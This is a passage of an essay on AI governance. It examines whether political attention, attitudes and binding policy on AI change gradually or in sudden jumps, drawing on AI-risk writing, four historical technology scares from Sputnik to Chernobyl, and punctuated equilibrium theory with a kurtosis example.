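# Sudden shifts in policy attention and what they mean for AI governance

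## The claim that political leaders change their minds about AI slowly

AI governance is the effort to decide, through laws, institutions and agreements, how people may build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it consists of writing proposals, such as a licence for developers of the largest models, a duty to report accidents, or a treaty between states. A proposal has no effect until somebody with power wants it, so its writers need some view of how quickly powerful people change their minds. They often assume that this happens slowly, and often leave the assumption unstated. In this view, evidence builds up, officials get to know the subject, and measures that once sounded extreme become respectable one after another.

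There are reasons to doubt that political leaders change their minds about AI slowly. According to the political science theory of punctuated equilibrium, policy stays nearly still for long periods and then changes in rare, large jumps. Governments have also had to respond to frightening technologies before, and to AI itself between late 2022 and December 2026. Their record is hard to interpret without separating the different things "changing their minds" can mean, because these can change at different speeds.

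### Three versions of the assumption

The claim is about elites, which here means people whose position lets them make, shape or block policy, such as legislators, ministers, senior officials and heads of major firms. The term covers a committee chair who can deny a bill a hearing, but usually not a celebrated novelist.

The mildest version of the assumption is that elite *attention* to AI changes slowly. Attention is the time and agenda space that officials, legislators and the press give to an issue. An institution's agenda is the short list of issues it is actively dealing with at a given time. AI is on a cabinet's agenda when ministers must decide something about it this month, but not when the only sign of interest is an unused departmental report. A parliament that holds two hearings on AI one year and twenty the next is giving it far more attention, whatever its members think of it.

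A bolder version of the claim is that elite *attitudes* change slowly. Attitudes are what elites believe about an issue and which policies they favour. A senator who opposed licensing AI developers last year and supports it now has changed her attitude, even if she mentions the subject only once.

The strongest version of the claim is about *binding policy*, meaning laws, regulations and orders that require someone to act and carry a penalty for refusal. If binding policy always changes slowly, no burst of interest or change of mind will quickly turn a draft into law. In all three versions, "slowly" can mean that the change in any one year is small compared with the change over a decade, so last year's position is a good guide to this year's.

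Two more terms describe how a slow period might end. A focusing event is a sudden, striking event that draws the attention of the public and policymakers to a problem at the same time, such as a tanker running aground and spilling oil over a populated coast. A policy window is a short period in which a previously hopeless proposal has a real chance of adoption. In the months after the spill, for example, a bill on double hulls that had failed for years could pass.

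None of the three versions implies another. After the spill, legislators might hold a dozen hearings and only repeat the views they already held, so that attention jumps but attitudes don't change. Attitudes can also change faster than policy. An essay titled *Warning shots* points out that governments grasped the destructive power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one, and that after the Second World War the United States and the Soviet Union both professed to want complete nuclear disarmament but could not agree on the details. If they were sincere, their attitudes had changed within a few years, but they never reached a binding agreement. Policy can also change without attitudes changing, as when a president signs an order that officials had drafted for some other purpose. A rapid change in any of the three need not lead to restrictions on AI, since a government that suddenly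 notices AI may decide to subsidise it.

### The argument before ChatGPT

Writers on AI risk first asked whether elites would respond adequately to dangerous AI at all, and said less about how fast. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, asked whether the world's elites would handle the creation of human-level AI well enough without special efforts by people already worried about it. In the follow-up, *Elites and AI*, he answered "probably not", though he thought the question deserved more work.

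Muehlhauser also set out the best case he could find for the opposite answer, using an outline he credited to the researcher Carl Shulman. The argument is that if visible signals precede AI, elites will probably take safety measures, as they did over the risk of asteroid strikes. Safety is also more clearly in people's selfish interests here than it is with climate change. Visible signals are likely, because progress in vision, speech and games has mostly followed smooth curves. The measures will probably be enough, because leaders can find good experts by crude markers such as Nobel prizes, and because early AI systems can help make later ones safe. Muehlhauser doubted every step of this argument. He wrote that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and he put the chance that AI would arrive without visible signals above 10%. Without such signals, leaders would have nothing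 to prompt their attention, but they could fail to act on a warning even if they paid close attention and had the right attitudes.

Stefan Schubert (2016) argued in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* that forecasters tend to be too pessimistic. They tend to assume that people will sleepwalk into a disaster, when people who see one coming often work hard to prevent it. His examples include Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would do nothing to avert revolution, and the fear that computers would fail at the turn of the year 2000. He gave two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will interfere with it. Forecasters also fail to separate predictions (what will happen) from warnings (what will happen if nobody acts), so readers mistake warnings for overly pessimistic predictions. Some forecasters may even prefer to present a warning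 as a prediction because it frightens people into preventing the disaster.

Schubert offered this as one consideration among several, and he warned that optimism could defeat itself in the same way. He later listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely: the catastrophe comes too fast; it is uncertain or hard to observe (he gave advanced AI as a possible case); it is visible, but voters find other concerns more pressing; conflict or free-riding gets in the way; or the problem proves technically harder than it looked. The conditions about speed, visibility and salience mainly affect whether anyone notices in time, so they concern attention. Conflict and technical difficulty would delay binding policy even after everyone had noticed.

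Schubert's examples are weak evidence. One reader replied that only a representative sample of past predictions could establish the bias. Another cited the First World War and the 2008 financial crisis, when people who expected somebody to step in were disappointed. Schubert answered that sleepwalking into disaster does happen, but less often than people expect. Neither side has the representative sample needed to show who is right.

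Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gave the best-known argument on the pessimistic side in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities. Yudkowsky starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Of eight groups of three, five did nothing. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. In a group, everyone tries to look calm while checking how the others react. A fire alarm breaks this deadlock, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, because it creates common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out.

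Yudkowsky claims that AGI will have no fire alarm. There may be many signs that it is close, but each will be open to dispute. People close to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. People further from the work know even less. In a survey of machine-learning researchers that Yudkowsky cites, the forecast for full automation dropped from 121 years away to 44 when the question was worded slightly differently, which suggests that respondents had no stable forecast. He expects AGI to seem a more respectable subject as it gets close, with experts still disagreeing in the last years or months before it arrives.

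Most of this concerns whether scientists believe AGI is imminent, which is a narrower question than whether people are willing to regulate AI. A legislator can vote for a safety test without any opinion on when AGI will come. The smoke experiment also implies, though Yudkowsky does not pursue this, that if many people are privately worried but publicly calm, their public positions can change very fast once a few respected figures openly show concern. His mechanism explains a long silence well, but it does not predict that the silence will end gradually.

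### The dispute of 2023

The COVID-19 pandemic was an early test of such expectations outside AI. In *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, Sammy Martin (2020) collected predictions from early in the pandemic, including some by government scientists, and found that many underestimated how strongly governments and individuals would react. Some forecasters thought governments would not impose measures against the virus, while others thought people would not comply with them.

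After OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, the argument turned to AI itself. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Matthew Barnett (2023) found "the assumption of an inattentive humanity" in a lot of earlier writing. One example was a scenario by the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn in which AI systems cause alarming incidents that drop out of the news as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert had objected at the time that people understand oil spills and do not normally fear that one will lead to a series of others, whereas harm from a new, poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year would alarm them more. Barnett thought events had supported Schubert's view, citing President Biden's executive order on AI, the British AI safety summit, a congressional hearing, and open letters from scientists, all of which came while AI was still fairly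 harmless. He gave a 60 to 90% probability that before 2035 the United States would adopt rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception by the most powerful models.

Nearly everything on Barnett's list is a sign of attention. The executive order comes closest to binding policy, and the attitudes of the people involved have to be inferred. In a comment on Barnett's essay, Harrison Durland asked for base rates on how often a great deal of political talk has led to real action. He feared that governments would delay the action, dilute it, or turn to the next crisis. Martin defended Barnett's optimism in the same discussion. He argued that people who had seen the danger early mistook governments' silence for incapacity, when officials simply had not yet found the evidence convincing. Now that officials were convinced, he argued, they would act, though perhaps not well. That would explain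 why attention and attitudes could shift together, but it does not answer Durland's question about how often talk leads to action.

Barnett was optimistic that society would respond, but he expected it to do so gradually. He thought capabilities would grow "continuously and noticeably over years", with regulation becoming stricter and broader alongside them. So people can assume slow change whether they think leaders will do far too little or eventually do about enough.

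### What the assumption does to plans

If political leaders change their minds about AI slowly, it makes sense to persuade them gradually and ask for what they will accept now. A reporting requirement this year makes a testing requirement easier next year, and an advocate who demands a licensing regime too early may be ignored where a modest request would have been considered. If leaders change their minds suddenly, modest requests are still useful but not enough. Somebody must also work out measures that nobody in power will yet accept, because a policy window may close before a team starting from nothing can produce a usable text.

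*Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023), an online discussion among people who work on AI safety, opened with the question of why nobody had drawn up plans for that year's surge of public interest. A researcher at an industry lab replied that he had long expected the subject to go mainstream but was surprised by how suddenly it did. Had he foreseen this, he would have wanted the community to have more "huge asks" ready. Instead he had implicitly assumed that the strength of the requests "would ratchet upwards gradually" as more people were persuaded. This is one person's recollection and hindsight may have affected it, but it shows the assumption influencing a plan, which is rarer than seeing it in an argument.

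Another participant defended the lack of preparation, arguing that the community had been tiny and mostly technical, and that no one could know in advance which policies to ask for, so any plan would have gone out of date every couple of years. But Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, did prepare. During 2022 he came to expect a surge of interest, partly because well-connected people he met at a party were growing anxious about AI before ChatGPT appeared. He moved much of his time from technical work to writing for wider audiences, and he held back one finished paper for months so that it would come out alongside GPT-4, OpenAI's next major model. He prepared explanations of the risk rather than draft laws, but his example suggests that someone looking for a sudden shift can see it coming.

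The advice to prepare for jumps has since become more explicit. *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* argues that building coalitions step by step is unlikely to be enough, and urges people to build plans and capacity for a sharp shift in the Overton window, the range of positions a politician can hold without seeming extreme. It names an AI disaster as the most likely trigger, followed by mass unemployment. Others have treated the expectation of a jump as a reason for calm. Another essay titled *Warning shots* describes how its author had assumed that an alarming incident would prompt politicians to legislate in time, but came to question this. Expecting sudden change is dangerous if it leads people to wait for an incident instead of preparing for it.

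Preparing for a sudden shift that never comes wastes drafting time and leaves outdated proposals. Preparing only for gradual change leaves officials to adopt whatever is at hand if a sudden shift comes. Barnett quotes an old joke about how governments reason in a crisis: something must be done, this is something, therefore this must be done. Unneeded preparation is the less serious mistake, but the wasted work can add up over thirty years. How much to prepare therefore depends on how often sudden shifts happen and how long the opportunities to act last.

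### What would count as evidence

Attention is the easiest of the three to measure, because one can count hearings, bills, speeches and news articles month by month. Steady growth that changes pace little after shocking events would support the claim that attention moves slowly. If most of a decade's rise happens within a few months, the claim is false, even if attention later falls again, since a rapid fall is also a sudden change.

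To tell whether attitudes have changed, researchers need to compare the same people at two dates, because a legislature can look as if it has changed its mind when an election has only changed its members. As the smoke experiment illustrates, public statements are a poor guide, because a minister who speaks up may have held the view for years. Better evidence comes from repeated confidential surveys, or from positions people or firms take to their own disadvantage, such as a vote against one's own party or a firm's support for a rule that would delay its products. If attitudes change slowly, individuals should hold much the same views before and after a shock, even as they spend more time on the issue. If many of them come to favour measures they had opposed, within months and to their own disadvantage, that is evidence against the claim.

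The speed of binding policy can be measured from the event to the date when obligations take force, or from the first serious draft to that same date. A law that passes three months after a disaster looks sudden by the first measure, but its first serious draft may be fifteen years old. Both measures matter to a proposal writer, because early drafting would be useful if laws follow events quickly but rely on old drafts. Voluntary pledges and summit declarations do not count here, however prominent they are, and neither does a statute that a later government repeals before it takes force. The claim that binding policy moves slowly would gain support if shocks regularly produced talk and then nothing enforceable for years. Durland's request for base rates applies fully here, so the cases have to include the scares that led to no law, which are harder to find because fewer people wrote about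 them.

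## Technology shocks and the laws that followed, 1957 to 1986

Four well-documented scares show how quickly governments can act once a technology alarms them. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957. In 1962 newspapers reported that a sleeping pill had deformed thousands of babies. Molecular biologists warned about their own experiments in 1974, and a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. People remember such cases because change followed, so the cases can't show how often shocks lead to change, but they can show how long a law took when one followed and how much of it people had worked out beforehand.

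### Sputnik, 1957

Before Sputnik was launched in October 1957, the United States had no civilian space agency, and advocates of federal aid to schools had failed for about a decade. Stewart McClure, then chief clerk of the Senate committee that handled education, recalled in a 1983 interview that the Senate passed many aid bills, but all of them died in the House of Representatives. He blamed the US Chamber of Commerce, which opposed federal money for local schools, and quarrels over communism, race and religion. An amendment against racial discrimination was enough to kill a bill. General indifference among elites was not the obstacle, since President Eisenhower had sought money for school construction, and *Knowledgeable Human Capital and Education in the Eisenhower Administration* (Johanningmeier, 2012) describes several committees he set up before Sputnik to study the shortage of scientists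 and engineers.

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. The launch shocked the public far more than it shocked officials. Leaders learned how Americans would react, but little about Soviet rockets that they could not have known already. According to a history of the Pentagon's research agency ARPA by Richard J. Barber Associates, Eisenhower had received an intelligence estimate in November 1956 that the Soviet Union could launch a satellite after November 1957. In 1946, analysts at Project RAND, an Air Force research group, had predicted that the first satellite would affect world opinion about as much as the atomic bomb had. Some leaders still belittled Sputnik. In NASA's *Legislative Origins of the National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958* (1998), a collection of participants' recollections, the physicist Guyford Stever said that this ended only with Sputnik 2 a month later,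 which was big enough to suggest a weapon.

The United States created two agencies and passed an education law within a year of Sputnik's launch. Defense Secretary Neil McElroy created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) by directive on 7 February 1958, four months after the launch, according to DARPA's *ARPA Is Born*. Eisenhower signed the act creating NASA on 29 July, almost ten months after the launch, and the National Defense Education Act on 2 September, almost eleven months after it.

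The three differ in how much of this existed on paper beforehand. In 1954 a congressional committee had recommended that the Defense Secretary's office fund basic research directly instead of leaving it to the armed services. Richard J. Barber Associates described this as inventing an ARPA on paper. Scientists who advised the government had also spent the early 1950s arguing for more basic research and for a voice in the White House. When Sputnik flew, they had "a rather complete agenda", and Eisenhower adopted nearly all of it. However, James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the scientists' main spokesman, later said he could not claim to have had an embryonic ARPA in mind when he testified in 1956.

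Work on the text of the NASA act began only after Sputnik's launch. Paul Dembling, the top lawyer at the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a federal research body, started drafting it in January or early February 1958. The Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission also wanted to run the space programme, and Dembling told his superiors that "Washington operates on the first draft that it gets". He studied past rulings by the Attorney General and the General Accounting Office on what agencies were allowed to do, and worded his draft to secure each power. Five officials then based the administration's bill on his draft, and he recalled that its terms on the new agency's powers and functions survived largely unchanged. Eisenhower sent the bill to Congress on 2 April, and both houses had passed versions of it by 16 June, according to NASA.

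Dembling wrote quickly, but he was building on existing work. NACA was already spending about a quarter of its budget on space research, and had kept quiet about it for fear of criticism in Congress. Sputnik made this work an asset. The participants disagreed about how much else it changed. Gerald Siegel, who had worked for the Senate majority leader Lyndon Johnson, thought that without Johnson the act would have come in 1959 or 1960, while Stever considered satellites inevitable once there were ballistic missiles. Several participants had been on Johnson's staff, which is a reason to discount their estimate of his importance. Both views imply that Sputnik brought forward the agency's creation by some years at most.

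The ideas in the education bill predated Sputnik. Soon after the launch, McClure wrote to his committee chairman, Senator Lister Hill of Alabama, that Sputnik was the opportunity supporters of school aid had been waiting for. Committee staff consulted scientific societies, engineers and language teachers, and had a list of proposals by mid-December and a bill in January. In the House, Representative Carl Elliott, also of Alabama, was working on education legislation too. In the broadcaster WHYY's *Why Sputnik’s signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms*, an aide who was with Elliott recalled that they were holding education hearings out of town when the news came, and that Elliott wanted to go home at once because this was their chance.

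The earlier bills, which had kept failing, would have paid for school buildings and teachers' salaries. The 1958 act instead paid for science and language teaching, student loans and graduate fellowships, all justified as defence. McClure invented the title, which he thought horrible and very hard to attack. It allowed Hill, a Southerner, to support an education bill without a fight over segregation. Opponents still won some changes. The House threw out federal scholarships, leaving loans. A senator's last-minute amendment made recipients swear loyalty to the United States and sign a statement that they did not support groups seeking to overthrow the government. Universities protested, mainly against the signed statement, and Congress repealed that part in 1962. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies had lost the means to block this version of federal aid, but nothing in McClure's account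 suggests that they had come to support federal aid itself.

Ponte (2016), in *The First Line of Defense*, disputes the usual account that Sputnik caused the education act. She argues that educators and officials had been describing education as part of national defence since about 1939, and that the act was the culmination of their work. This explains why Congress accepted the defence argument so readily, but not why a bill passed in 1958 after earlier bills had failed in 1955, 1956 and 1957. Sputnik is still the most likely explanation for the timing.

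All three creations lasted, though not always in the form their makers intended. ARPA lost most of its space projects to NASA and the armed services within about two years. Its budget fell from half a billion dollars to just over $200 million, but it survives as DARPA. Eisenhower saw the education act as a temporary response to an emergency, and Congress at first authorised its fellowships for only four fiscal years. Ponte notes that Congress has renewed the act in some form ever since, and Johanningmeier considers it a model for the much larger school aid act of 1965.

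Sputnik is weaker evidence about regulation than its fame suggests. The laws that followed it created agencies and authorized spending. Apart from the loyalty oath, they restricted hardly anyone, and no industry stood to lose from them.

### Thalidomide, 1962

Drug regulation did face opposition from industry. A 1938 law required American companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. They could start selling it 60 days after filing if the agency did not object, as American Nurse's *FDA marks 50 years of Kefauver-Harris amendment* explains. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee began holding hearings on the industry in December 1959, and in April 1961 he introduced a bill to lower drug prices, limit patents and require proof of effectiveness. By the early summer of 1962, his colleagues on the Judiciary Committee had removed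 much of the bill.

The German manufacturer of thalidomide, a sedative, had already withdrawn it in November 1961, after doctors linked it to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. For eight months this made little difference in Congress. Then, on 15 July 1962, the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to approve the drug for sale in the United States. Kefauver had helped bring the story to the press because his bill was losing momentum. Readers soon learned that the American company had given doctors more than 2.5 million tablets for trials, in which about 20,000 patients took them. The FDA eventually identified 17 American cases of birth defects linked to the drug, according to its exhibit *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*.

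The tragedy and the focusing event were therefore separate. The deformities were public knowledge in Europe long before they became a political issue in Washington, and a senator who already had a bill had some control over when that happened.

President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris amendments on 10 October 1962, 87 days after the article. Congress had passed them unanimously, according to an FDA history of the drug laws. The amendments required companies to prove that a drug worked before selling it and to report harmful reactions. They also ended the rule that let a drug go on sale if the agency did not object, and required researchers to get patients' consent in most trials of unapproved drugs.

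Most of the new provisions came from the bill that was already pending and were only loosely related to the disaster. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, so a test of effectiveness would not have kept it off the market. Kefauver had wanted that test for other reasons, and the scandal got it passed. His price controls were never restored, perhaps because nobody could present them as a way to prevent birth defects. Some provisions, such as the requirement for patients' consent, did address what the public had just learned about the trials.

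The effectiveness requirement is still the basis of American drug approval. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of a prepared proposal (a policy drafted in usable form before a policy window opens) becoming lasting, enforceable law. The unanimous vote is weak evidence of legislators' attitudes, because some who had weakened the bill in June voted for a stronger one in the autumn. Some may have changed their minds, but voting against drug safety that year would have been politically damaging for any of them.

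### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1978

In 1974 the technique of joining genes from different organisms was about a year old. No federal rule dealt with it, and there had been no accident. The closest thing to a shock came that July, when eleven scientists led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments until someone had assessed the hazards. Some of these experiments would have given bacteria antibiotic resistance they did not naturally have, and others would have put genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. The scientists also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines.

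This voluntary moratorium had no penalty for breaking it, but as far as anyone knows, scientists kept to it for the seven months it lasted. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with graded precautions. The riskier the experiment, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and for many experiments researchers would use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside it. The NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines and issued them on 23 June 1976, 23 months after the letter. Researchers who broke the guidelines could lose their NIH funding, but companies working with their own money could ignore them.

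Public alarm over recombinant DNA research grew after scientists had largely settled the matter among themselves. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard, halted some planned experiments for several months. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977, most of which would have extended federal rules to private laboratories. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a new commission to regulate all such research. He gave up his bill that autumn, others were still pending in 1978, and none became law.

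Congress could have passed a short statute making the existing NIH guidelines compulsory for everyone, but the bills failed. Scientists who had raised the alarm now lobbied against legislation, and new experiments suggested that the standard laboratory strain of bacteria was very hard to make dangerous. The bills' sponsors also disagreed about whether federal law should preempt, or override, stricter rules in places like Cambridge. The subject became less urgent with each month of argument, and in December 1978 the NIH itself relaxed the guidelines.

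An advocate of regulation could call this a missed chance to legislate, but Congress may equally have dropped the law as the evidence for it weakened. Later experience with the technique favours the second reading, though the two are hard to separate because alarm faded partly for good reasons. The lasting result was the guidelines, which the scientists had drafted and which needed no vote in Congress. After many amendments, they still apply to institutions that receive NIH money for this kind of research.

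### Chernobyl, 1986

Before April 1986, no worldwide treaty required a government to tell its neighbours about a nuclear accident. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania, experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, had written two sets of voluntary guidelines. The 1984 set covered helping another state in an emergency, and the 1985 set covered reporting releases of radioactive material that might cross a border.

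Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. Five months after the explosion, on 26 September, the IAEA's member states adopted two conventions. The first requires states to promptly notify others of an accident that could spread significant radiation across a border. The second sets out how states ask for help and give it. The notification convention entered into force on 27 October 1986 and the assistance convention on 26 February 1987.

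Government experts had negotiated both texts in under four weeks that summer, working from the earlier guidelines. Chatham House, a British think tank, attributes this speed to a cross-border threat that nobody could ignore and to the IAEA already existing as a place to negotiate. It adds that Cold War tensions had blocked binding agreements until then. More generally, it argues that crises speed up the use of existing institutions but rarely create them from scratch. Chernobyl fits this claim well, while NASA fits less neatly because it was a new agency, though built around an old one.

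Governments agreed on the conventions quickly partly because of what they left out. The conventions set no rules for designing or running reactors, although both had gone wrong at Chernobyl. They also give nobody a right to inspect reactors and provide no compensation for countries that the fallout reached. States may report accidents involving nuclear weapons but don't have to. A government that fails to report an accident it was required to report faces only embarrassment and a possible legal dispute, and it can opt out of compulsory dispute settlement. A treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants followed only in June 1994 and entered into force in October 1996, and even that treaty relies on states reviewing one another's reports.

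Both 1986 conventions are still in force. They bind states under international law but carry no penalties, so they are not binding policy in the full sense. Governments agreed within months to warn each other about accidents, but took eight years to agree on general duties to prevent them.

### The four cases compared

Of the four statutes, the drug amendments passed soonest after their shock, in three months, and only their main text was already before Congress. Measured from Kefauver's first bill, they took eighteen months. The NASA act took longer after its shock, but its drafting began only in 1958, so it was faster when measured from the start of work on the bill. Four cases cannot show that a ready draft causes speed, because they also differ in who opposed the measure and how much it required of them. The failed bills of 1977 show that a ready draft can still fail to pass.

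| Case | Time from shock to law | Draft ready? | Durable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, October 1957 | ARPA: 4 months, by directive. NASA act: almost 10 months. Education act: 11 months | ARPA: a similar body proposed in 1954. NASA act: no, drafted from early 1958. Education act: old ideas, new bill | Yes, though ARPA soon lost most of its space work |
| Thalidomide, July 1962 | 87 days from the *Washington Post* story | Yes, a weakened bill was pending | Yes |
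| Recombinant DNA, July 1974 | No federal statute. NIH guidelines after 23 months | Not in 1974. By 1977 the guidelines could have served as one | Guidelines yes, in relaxed form |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | 5 months to adoption of two conventions, 6 and 10 months to entry into force | Partly, as voluntary guidelines from 1984 and 1985 | Yes, but without safety rules or penalties |

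## Punctuated equilibrium: why policy stands still and then jumps

Famous shocks such as Sputnik are a poor guide to how policy changes in ordinary years, so political scientists have counted hearings, laws and budget changes in complete government records spanning several decades. When they began, the leading theory was that policy changes a little at a time. That theory describes most years well, but not the years in which most of the change happens.

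### Incrementalism

Charles Lindblom set out this older view, incrementalism, in "The Science of Muddling Through" (1959). According to Robinson's encyclopedia entry *Punctuated Equilibrium*, Lindblom gave three reasons why policymakers take small steps. They need wide agreement, which is easier to get for a small change. They know less about what a proposal would do the further it departs from current practice. And a large mistake may be hard to undo. In 1964 Aaron Wildavsky applied the idea to the US federal budget. He argued that politicians took last year's budget as given and made only small changes, because reopening the whole budget would have revived old quarrels.

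Incrementalists claimed that policy changes in small yearly steps, which can add up to large changes over time. A programme that grows by 3.5% a year doubles in twenty years. Their claim leads to a prediction that researchers can test. If many independent pressures act on a budget, and the budget responds in proportion to their sum, its yearly changes should follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), in which moderate changes are fairly common and very large ones almost never happen.

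Wildavsky himself found exceptions. In 1966 he and two colleagues fitted simple rules to the budgets of federal agencies. The rules worked in most years, but occasionally an agency's budget broke its rule for a short period or switched to a new one. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) point out in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* that the three reported these breaks but left them out of their model. In 1975 Paul Schulman added that some programmes cannot start small. A government can try out a welfare scheme in a few towns, but a space programme has to be large from the start. According to Robinson, the argument then stalled. Incrementalists could point to the many quiet years and their critics to the important exceptions, and the two sides never agreed on how large a change could be and still count as incremental.

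### How a policy monopoly forms and breaks

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain both the long periods of stable policy and the sudden changes with one theory in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They took the name "punctuated equilibrium" from the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould, who had argued that species in the fossil record stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly.

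Punctuated equilibrium theory starts from limited attention. A government faces thousands of issues, but its leaders can think about only a few at a time. They leave the rest to specialists: agency officials, committee members, and the firms and interest groups that deal with them. Many of these groups of specialists work at once, each on its own subject and mostly out of public view.

Sometimes one interest comes to dominate such a group. Baumgartner and Jones call the result a policy monopoly, a small group of institutions and interests that controls an issue and the accepted way of describing it. That description, called the policy image, mixes facts with feelings. Few people will want to oppose a policy they associate with progress or national security, and outsiders assume they have nothing to add if it sounds technical. In his textbook chapter *Punctuated Equilibrium*, Paul Cairney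 (2011) adds that insiders often present the main problem as solved, so that only details seem to remain.

A policy monopoly absorbs pressure for change. Critics win a small concession, or their complaint goes to a committee that already supports the policy, and the policy stays close to what it was. Baumgartner and Jones call this negative feedback, because each disturbance sets off a response that reduces it. Bargaining among the specialists still produces the small adjustments that the incrementalists had observed.

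Opponents can break a monopoly by changing the image, the venue or both. Changing the image means drawing attention to another side of the same subject, which may not require new facts. A pesticide can poison rivers for decades while the public discusses only the pests it kills. A venue is an institution with the authority to decide, such as a court, a state government or a committee. In Cairney's example, American environmental groups kept losing before a federal agency, so they turned to members of Congress who had not dealt with the subject before. Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which gave such groups another venue by making it easier for them to go to court. A new image gives more people a reason to seek a say in the decision, and these newcomers bring further ways of describing the problem.

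At this point the feedback can become positive, with each change making the next one larger. Press coverage prompts hearings, and the hearings produce more coverage. Baumgartner and colleagues illustrate this with crime in the United States in the late 1960s. Press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who named it the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings on it all rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice, adjusted for inflation, doubled between 1969 and 1972. The three measures then stopped moving together, and crime policy was left to specialists again. Baumgartner and colleagues say they cannot tell which of the three was the main cause.

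When attention moves on, the new agencies and rules usually stay, so a few years of excitement can set policy for decades. But a proposal can attract attention and still fail, as the American bills on recombinant DNA did in 1977.

### Nuclear power in the United States

The main case in the 1993 book is civilian nuclear power. After the Second World War, Congress gave responsibility for it to a single Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and to the Atomic Energy Commission, which came to both promote and regulate the industry. Nuclear power had an excellent public image. Baumgartner and Jones recall in *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), their outline for the book, that Americans in 1955 expected atomic electricity to be "too cheap to meter". Supporters also promised cleaner air and less dependence on imported oil. Once the policy was in place, the public and the press lost interest and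 left the details to the commission, the committee and the companies.

So attention first created the monopoly and later destroyed it. Baumgartner and Jones distinguish waves of enthusiasm, in which the public wants a problem solved and leaves the solution to experts, from waves of criticism, in which people who have been shut out draw others into the conflict. Both produce many news stories, so counting stories isn't enough to tell them apart.

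For this reason Baumgartner and Jones measured the tone of coverage as well as its amount. They tracked press attention through the *Readers' Guide to Periodical Literature*, an index of American magazine articles, and political attention through congressional hearings, as Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson describe in *Studying Policy Dynamics*. From the late 1960s environmentalists, local activists and some nuclear scientists raised doubts about safety, often at the public hearings the government held before licensing a plant. By the 1970s coverage had grown, and negative articles were beginning to outnumber positive ones. More congressional committees took up the subject and became increasingly critical of the industry.

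Congress then changed the institutions. In 1974 it voted to abolish the Atomic Energy Commission and to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion, and in 1977 it abolished the Joint Committee. Electricity companies had ordered about forty reactors in 1973, but from 1975 they ordered only a handful a year.

The accident at Three Mile Island came after all this, in March 1979. Robinson treats it as the best example of a jump. He says attention to nuclear power changed slowly for most of the century, then rose sharply after the accident and reinforced itself. Cairney dates the change in nuclear power's image about a decade earlier. Robinson's date may be right for attention, but Cairney's better fits the end of the monopoly, because the commission had been gone for more than four years when the reactor failed. The accident made a recovery much harder, but most of the change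 had already happened without a disaster to start it.

The companies also had economic reasons to stop ordering reactors. Plants were running far over budget, and demand for electricity grew more slowly after the oil crisis of 1973. Safety rules added to the cost, so the economic and political explanations are hard to separate. The records of press tone and hearings show that the image, the venues and the policy all changed in the same period, but they don't show how much of the decline each caused.

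The case also shows how slow a "jump" can be. The image took several years to change, and by then, as Cairney notes, the country had invested too much to reverse course easily. Existing plants kept running while plans for new ones collapsed. This is abrupt on the scale of a century, but a campaigner at the time would have had years to notice the change and prepare.

### A test for jumps

Nuclear power could still be an exception that Baumgartner and Jones chose because it fitted. A better test uses all the yearly changes in a long record, large and small, and looks at how they are distributed. The usual measure is kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a distribution has many tiny changes and a few very large ones. If x stands for each change, μ for the average change and n for the number of changes, the kurtosis k is

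k = [Σ(x − μ)⁴ / n] ÷ [Σ(x − μ)² / n]²

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, however wide it is. Because kurtosis uses fourth powers, a change twenty times as big as another counts 160,000 times as much in the formula's numerator.

Suppose that of a hundred yearly changes to a budget, ninety are 1% and ten are 20%, with as many rises as cuts of each size, so the average change is zero. The average squared change is (90 × 1 + 10 × 400) / 100 = 40.9. The average fourth power is (90 × 1 + 10 × 160,000) / 100 = 16,000.9. Dividing 16,000.9 by 40.9² gives a kurtosis of about 9.6.

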